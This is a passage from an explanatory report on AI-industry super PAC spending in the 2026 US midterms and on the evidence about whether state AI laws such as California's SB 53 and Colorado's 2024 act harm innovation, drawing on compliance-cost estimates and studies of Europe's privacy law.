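Adam Kovacevich, the founder of Chamber of Progress, thought both networks were partly sending a message to other politicians, with Leading the Future warning that it would target anyone who pushed AI regulation without the industry's input and Public First promising to defend them. The Illinois legislature still passed its audit law in May, while Leading the Future was campaigning against Bores. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia won his June race for the state Senate after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill and he had made AI money an issue in his campaign.

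### Advertisements that barely mentioned AI

Many of the networks' ads elsewhere could have come from any political group. In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad calling the Republican Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The ad did not mention AI explicitly and referred only to technology investment to "defeat China" (The Texas Tribune, 2026). *I got crushed* (2026) found the text of ads from both camps very generic.

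Polls help explain the choice. In an NBC News poll in March, 57 percent of voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, so an ad praising the industry could have hurt the candidate. In a survey by Blue Rose Research, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th of 39, so a candidate who promised stricter safety frameworks would have been talking about something few voters put first.

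The share of 14-to-29-year-olds who said AI made them excited fell from 36 to 22 percent in a year, while the share who said it made them angry rose from 22 to 31 percent, according to Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Midterms, The OpenAI Serial Liar Problem*.

Generic ads also make the results harder to interpret, because a voter who chose Gober for his support of Trump was not expressing an opinion about state AI laws.

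### The November results

By October the AI groups were avoiding close races. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, although its network held $34 million. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats.

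In California, industry-aligned groups spent about $600,000 on Representative Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat, and $400,000 on Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had co-written the June preemption draft, and both candidates won.

The AI industry did worse in the closer races. The table below covers only AI industry spending, using figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

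| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from American Mission and a group that favors data centers | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 from Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (R) | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; $612,000 against her from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation | Don Davis (D) |
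| Florida 25th District | $260,000 from Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D); $857,000 from Public First for Scott Singer (R) | Jared Moskowitz (D) |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | About $270,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |
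| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) from the same group | Troy Jackson (D) |

Leading the Future's side won one of its four races in the table, and Public First's won two of its four. The candidates' parties predicted these results better than their network backing did. Democrats won eight of the nine races, and in the ninth the Republican's main opponent was an independent. Florida's was the only race in the table where the two networks backed opposing candidates, and Leading the Future backed the Democrat.

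### Why a win rate misleads

A super PAC can achieve a high win rate by giving modest sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. The clearest numbers are for Fairshake, although its money came from cryptocurrency. A Fairshake spokesman said its side had won 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent.

White separated the races by how competitive they were and got a slightly different total. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. If it had lost all 18, its win rate would still have been 80 percent. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing campaigns.

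Shaw (2026), in *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor*, reported in April that the industry had won nearly all the races it had entered. But Kovacevich noted that AI groups usually support incumbents, who overwhelmingly win anyway.

Dollar totals can mislead in the other direction. On the day after the election, White reported that AI and cryptocurrency groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of the losing money went to one race, in Ohio, where cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million trying to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. The totals therefore reflect Fairshake's results much more than the AI industry's.

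### What the results can show

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That overstates the results, because two of Public First's own candidates, Singer and Marques, also lost, and many of the defeats have simpler explanations.

One is the national swing. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, wrote that the country voted a bit more than four points further toward the Democrats than public information had suggested. Andrews won South Carolina by 4.4 points, so an unexpected swing of that size could account for nearly her whole margin. Elon Musk also failed to keep Congress Republican with far more money, an estimated $474 million, according to The Fulcrum's *Elon Musk spent $474M trying to save Congress for Republicans* (2026).

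Data centers are another possible explanation. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day, and Andrews nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". This was a backlash against the AI industry, but people can object to a data center's demand for water or electricity without having a view on incident reporting or training-data summaries. Graham might have lost fewer votes with different donors, or she might simply have been the weaker candidate, and one race is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

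The donors' own behavior is better evidence that they had lost confidence. In early October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Dayen (2026), in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag*, reported that even the industry's biggest donors were holding back because their support might hurt candidates more than it helped. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent. If it had believed its ads could win close races, it would have had good reason to buy more, though it may have been saving some of the money for later fights.

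Money spent on safe seats may still pay off. It was probably meant to earn the goodwill of candidates who would win anyway, so lawmakers' votes on preemption will be a better test of it than election results. Democrats won control of Congress, and House Democrats had opposed Obernolte's draft, so Leading the Future now needs support from the party that its largest general-election expenditure was meant to defeat.

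## Do these laws harm innovation? The evidence

Nobody has measured whether SB 53 or the laws modeled on it harm innovation. Most published forecasts are for broader laws, such as Colorado's 2024 act, and the largest depend heavily on their assumptions. The best measurements are of Europe's privacy law, which reduced investment and the supply of new products. But unlike SB 53, that law restricts what companies can do with data and covers businesses of every size.

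### The cost of complying

Compliance takes staff time because somebody has to write the safety framework, check that engineers follow it and file the reports. Much of this work is the same for a small company as for a large one. If compliance costs enough, a company will spend less on research or give up a product.

There seems to be no published estimate of what SB 53 costs a developer. The closest estimates are for a rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, which would have made developers of the most advanced models report to the government every quarter. The department expected reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each, according to AEI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA said this was far too low. Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, thought each developer might pay between $570,000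 and $815,500 a year.

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several chatbots to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours compliance would take. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The highest first-year estimate equals about 16 months of work for one full-time employee. Rinehart took the wide range as a sign that the law's costs were unpredictable, but it may only reflect poor estimates by the chatbots.

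His figures are for the bill as it stood in June 2025, before Governor Hochul removed the limit on deployment. They may also include work that developers were already doing. Pozza and colleagues note that, under the final act, a developer can meet the duty to report on a new model by including the information in its system card.

AEI's figure in the billions comes from California's rules on privacy and automated decisions. The state's economists assumed a business would need 240 to 360 hours of programming to comply with the rules on automated decisions, costing $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year. The total reached $835 million because the rules could apply to tens of thousands of businesses. A small company may also pay more per hour, since it often has to hire outside help. AEI found consultants charging $148 an hour for work the state had priced at $56.40.

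Official estimates like these are often too low or too high. AEI cites a federal review that found one agency had underestimated a paperwork burden by as much as $270 million and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours.

Another common figure comes from Europe. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of an AI system's total cost. That estimate dates from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the final text.

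### A worked example

The table below compares three possible yearly costs with $500 million, the revenue threshold in SB 53, and with the $2 million yearly budget of a hypothetical start-up. The first cost is the chatbots' highest estimate of hours for New York multiplied by $100.61, the hourly wage that California's economists used for lawyers. The second is Wan's highest figure, and the third is ten times that, in case that figure is too low.

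| Yearly cost | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of a $2 million budget |
|---|---|---|
| $283,000 | 0.06% | 14% |
| $815,500 | 0.16% | 41% |
| $8,155,000 | 1.6% | 408% |

The last column shows why founders worry about these rules and why the thresholds matter. A start-up with $2 million could not afford to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, so it would have no obligations under the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois.

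The company might still have to publish a training-data summary, because AB 2013 has no exemption for small companies. If a lawyer spent two weeks on it at the same wage, the summary would cost about $8,000, or 0.4 percent of the budget. An outside law firm would charge more.

A company with $500 million in revenue may be losing money, so it may have less to spare than its revenue suggests. But a developer of frontier models spends tens of millions of dollars or more on computing to train each one. Even an $8 million expense would be unlikely to stop it from building the next model.

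These figures exclude delay, which could cost a developer far more than paperwork if a rival released a similar model first. The risk of delay was a serious objection to SB 1047, which would have barred some releases, but it is a weak objection to SB 53 because that law doesn't let the state hold up a release.

### Where the job-loss forecasts come from

The most widely repeated forecast is about Colorado's 2024 act. Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado think tank, estimated that the act could leave the state with 30,359 fewer jobs and $5.5 billion less economic output in 2030 through its effect on developers and the wider technology sector.

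| What the institute assumed | Fewer jobs in 2030 | Lost output in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Venture investment grows 17 percent less | 328 | $61 million |
| Venture investment grows 39.6 percent less | 764 | $143 million |
| The whole technology sector adds about 40 percent less to growth | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |

Both percentages for venture investment come from an early study of Europe's privacy law. In the last step, the institute applied roughly the larger one to Colorado's entire technology sector, which made the estimated job losses about 40 times as large. But the study measured money raised by young companies, not the output of a whole industry. Much of the sector would also have had few duties under the act, which did not cover software for tasks such as recommending films.

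The Colorado Sun opinion article *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026) cited the 30,000-job and $5.5 billion figures but not the two smaller results. The institute had called 764 jobs the "more likely scenario" for the loss of venture investment alone.

The institute's other headline number, about 40,000 jobs, is for businesses that use AI. The institute assumed that the act would raise production costs by 1 percent in finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services, and used an economic model to calculate the consequences. The model can't show whether the act would raise costs by that much. The institute called 1 percent "highly conservative", but a hospital spends most of its money on staff, buildings and drugs, so a 1 percent rise in its total costs would be a lot to pay for assessing some of its software.

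Other organizations have made similar assumptions. The James Madison Institute warned that strict AI rules could cost Florida $38 billion a year. According to the Common Sense Institute, that figure is based solely on an assumed 1 percent loss of productivity.

For the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) extended the Colorado analysis to the whole country and estimated losses of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030. They wrote that the Common Sense Institute "projects" a 1 percent fall in productivity in Colorado, although the institute had assumed a 1 percent rise in costs. The Chamber used the result to argue against a patchwork of state laws. But the model applies the same requirements to every state, so it can't measure the cost to companies of complying with laws that differ between states.

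Crenshaw and Richards cite a more relevant survey, in which 65 percent of small businesses said they were concerned about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws, and a third said they would use AI less if they had to comply with rules like those in Colorado and California. But people don't always do what they say they will in surveys, and the frontier laws would not apply to these businesses.

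CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) gives the largest estimate. CCIA calculated that if Congress overrode state AI laws, the federal government would gain $561 billion in tax revenue over ten years and save $39 billion on contracts. To estimate the tax revenue, CCIA used a forecast that AI would raise the country's output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and credited the entire increase to preemption. This makes sense only if AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained in force. To estimate the contract savings, CCIA assumed that uniform rules would increase the use of AI by 20 percent.

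No one can check the Colorado forecasts against what happened, because the state never enforced the act. The App Association, a trade group, told S&P Global that the full economic impact of differing state laws "remains uncertain", although it saw a high risk for small businesses.

### What Europe's privacy law did

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018. It requires companies to get people's informed consent before collecting their data, lets people see and erase the data a company holds on them, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. It could reduce investment by making products more expensive to build and by leaving investors unsure what regulators would accept.

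In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) compared funding for young technology companies in Europe and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. Their method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that European funding would have followed the American trend without the law. They found that, relative to the United States, Europe had 17.6 percent fewer deals a week and the average deal raised 39.6 percent less money. Companies up to three years old were affected most. Two of the three economists acknowledged support from the NET Institute, and Wagman also acknowledged support from Data Catalyst.

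That version covered only about four months after the law took effect. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) summarizes the published version, which used data from January 2014 to April 2019 and found 26.1 percent fewer deals a month. The decline was about 31 percent for companies that relied more on data. It was largest in the first six months, and some of it lasted through the next six.

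The comparison would be misleading if something else had hurt European start-ups at the same time. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, a later study by the same three economists and Mario Leccese, partly addressed this problem by also comparing industries that depend heavily on data with those that do not. It still found a relative decline of 19.2 percent in the funding rounds that American investors joined without a European partner.

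*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47.2 percent.

Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, so their loss probably did little harm. The drop in new apps mattered more, because developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed, and the number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much as the number overall. Janßen and colleagues estimated that in the long run the law would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32 percent, without counting the value of better privacy.

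Their study, unlike the funding studies, had no good comparison group, because the law applied to any app that handled Europeans' data, wherever its developer was. The decline also began before the law took effect, which they attribute to developers preparing for it. A survey of 650 German app developers supports their explanation. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app.

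Together, these studies are good evidence that a broad technology law can discourage new companies and products. They apply to some AI laws more than others. Colorado's 2024 act had the most in common with GDPR, since it would have covered ordinary businesses and required regular assessments. AB 2013 also covers small developers, but it requires them to describe their data and doesn't stop them from using it. SB 53 and the laws based on it don't regulate data, and they put their main duties on a few very large companies, which are unlike the young start-ups and small app developers that GDPR hurt.

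A law on large companies could still affect small ones that depend on them. Before GDPR took effect, Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple tightened the rules for start-ups that relied on their platforms, according to Jia and colleagues. A frontier developer could likewise pass costs on to start-ups that build on its models. But SB 53 gives developers little reason to do so, because it doesn't make them liable for what their customers do.

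### Have companies left?

Opponents of SB 1047 warned in 2024 that AI companies would leave California, and critics of Colorado's act predicted the same for their state. Axios' *Colorado is losing companies to rival states, report finds* (2026) describes a Colorado Chamber Foundation study of all kinds of business, which found that at least 98 companies had moved away or chosen another state since 2019 and that Colorado had lost at least 13,600 jobs as a result. In February 2026, the data company Palantir said it would move its headquarters from Denver to Miami.

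The yearly number of relocations rose from six in 2022 to 27 in 2025, according to Steamboat Pilot's *Nearly 100 Colorado businesses have left or scaled back operations since 2019*. Governor Polis signed the AI act during that period, so it may have influenced some of the decisions, but the chamber mainly blamed environmental and labor rules. Ten of the companies went to California, more than to any other state except Texas, and California would be an unlikely choice for a business trying to avoid AI regulation.

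Polis's administration responded that 160 companies had chosen Colorado since 2019 under a tax incentive program. The chamber had counted mostly losses and the state only gains, so neither figure measures the overall economy. Polis also told the *Wall Street Journal* that "far more" companies were arriving than leaving, PYMNTS reported.

Nobody seems to have made a similar count of AI companies in California since SB 53 and AB 2013 took effect in January 2026. The leading developers haven't acted as if either law were driving them out. xAI went to court over AB 2013, and OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, which it would have little reason to do if it planned to leave because of the law.

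Moving out of state would not help developers much anyway. Colorado's 2024 act applied to anyone doing business in the state, and California's AB 2013 covers any system offered to Californians. To escape either law, a developer would have to give up its customers in that state as well as its offices. Crenshaw and Richards also argue that national companies must follow the strictest state laws "no matter where they're headquartered". If they are right, the patchwork argument undermines the warning that companies will leave.

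The prediction that developers would stop releasing open-weight models is even harder to check. It depended on SB 1047's liability rules, which SB 53 lacks, so continued releases under SB 53 don't show that the critics were wrong. The Chinese lead in open-weight models began before SB 53, so the law can't explain it.

All of this is weak evidence that the laws are harmless. There is no otherwise identical state without SB 53 to compare with California, and funding and product launches depend far more on demand for AI, the supply of chips and competition between laboratories. SB 53 is also mild and had been in force for only eleven months by early December 2026, while the main duties in New York and Illinois had not yet begun. A harmful law might not show its effects so soon. A European law did affect funding there within months, but it was much more burdensome.

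Economists could get better evidence by comparing companies just above and just below a law's threshold. They can't do this for SB 1047, which was vetoed, and SB 53's heaviest duties apply to too few companies. Colorado's 2024 act, which partially exempted small businesses, would have been more useful, but the state did not keep the act.

### Do the rules protect large firms?

Some critics think these laws will help the largest companies by burdening their rivals. The Fortune opinion article *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argued that large companies can pay for lawyers in every state and influence new requirements, while start-ups can do neither. Perault and Ramaswamy similarly wrote that the costs would fall hardest on "Little Tech", their name for start-ups and entrepreneurs.

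Research on privacy law gives this claim some support. California's Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in 2020, gave people more control over what companies do with their data. Canayaz, Kantorovitch and Mihet (2021), in *Privacy Laws and Value of Personal Data*, studied 11,436 companies that make conversational AI and found that the law favored those that already held customer data. Customer ratings of their products rose, and they collected more data than their competitors.

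A later version, *Consumer Privacy and the Value of Consumer Data* (Mihet, Canayaz and Kantorovitch, 2022), used an economic model to explain this. When a law makes it harder to buy data, a company with few customers of its own has trouble replacing the data it used to buy.

That explanation doesn't apply to the frontier laws, which don't restrict the sale of anything a start-up needs. SB 53 and its successors also put the heavier burden on larger companies. This criticism fits AB 2013 better because it requires the same summary from a five-person company as from Google, though writing one is a small task.

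Large companies might benefit later if legislators lowered the thresholds and kept adding duties. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that early laws on new technology tend to favor large companies. Lawmakers know too little to write good rules, he says, so they rely on those companies, whose preferences then become law. He would leave most problems to general principles, such as the rule that people can sue over harm caused by carelessness.

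His warning about relying on big companies is reasonable, because much of SB 53 matches what the leading developers already did. But SB 1047's duty of reasonable care was based on the same general law of negligence that he prefers, and much of the industry fought it. Large companies accepted the disclosure rules most readily, perhaps because complying with them cost so little.

### Do clear rules build trust and investment?

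Supporters of the laws sometimes claim the opposite, that transparency is good for business. Customers and investors may be more willing to buy from a developer or lend to it if they can see how it manages risk. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that greater transparency "can advance accountability, competition, and public trust". According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), careful public assessment of the frameworks would let investors judge their exposure to AI risks. Neither source measured whether investors put in more money as a result.

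The most encouraging evidence again comes from California's privacy law. According to *Privacy Regulation and Fintech Lending*, online lenders cut their interest rates relative to other lenders and made more mortgages after the law took effect. This is probably because borrowers shared more information once they had control over it, so lenders could better tell who would repay. The law helped this market by giving customers a right they could use, but customers can't do much with an AI developer's plan for preventing biological attacks.

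Other studies of the same law are less encouraging. *Privacy Regulation and Data Processing Innovation* found that American companies filed fewer data-processing patents, including patents on ways to protect privacy, after the law took effect. Patel, Oghazi and Arunachalam, in *Does consumer privacy act influence firm performance in the retail industry?*, found no meaningful reaction in retailers' share prices when the law passed in 2018. The law seems to have helped lenders, however, so its effect on innovation depended a great deal on the industry.

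The largest developers had already published their safety frameworks before SB 53, so the frontier laws probably increase investors' trust less than supporters hope and also add less cost than opponents fear. Audits could increase trust more, because investors would no longer have to rely on a company's own account, but the first audits that Illinois requires are more than a year away.
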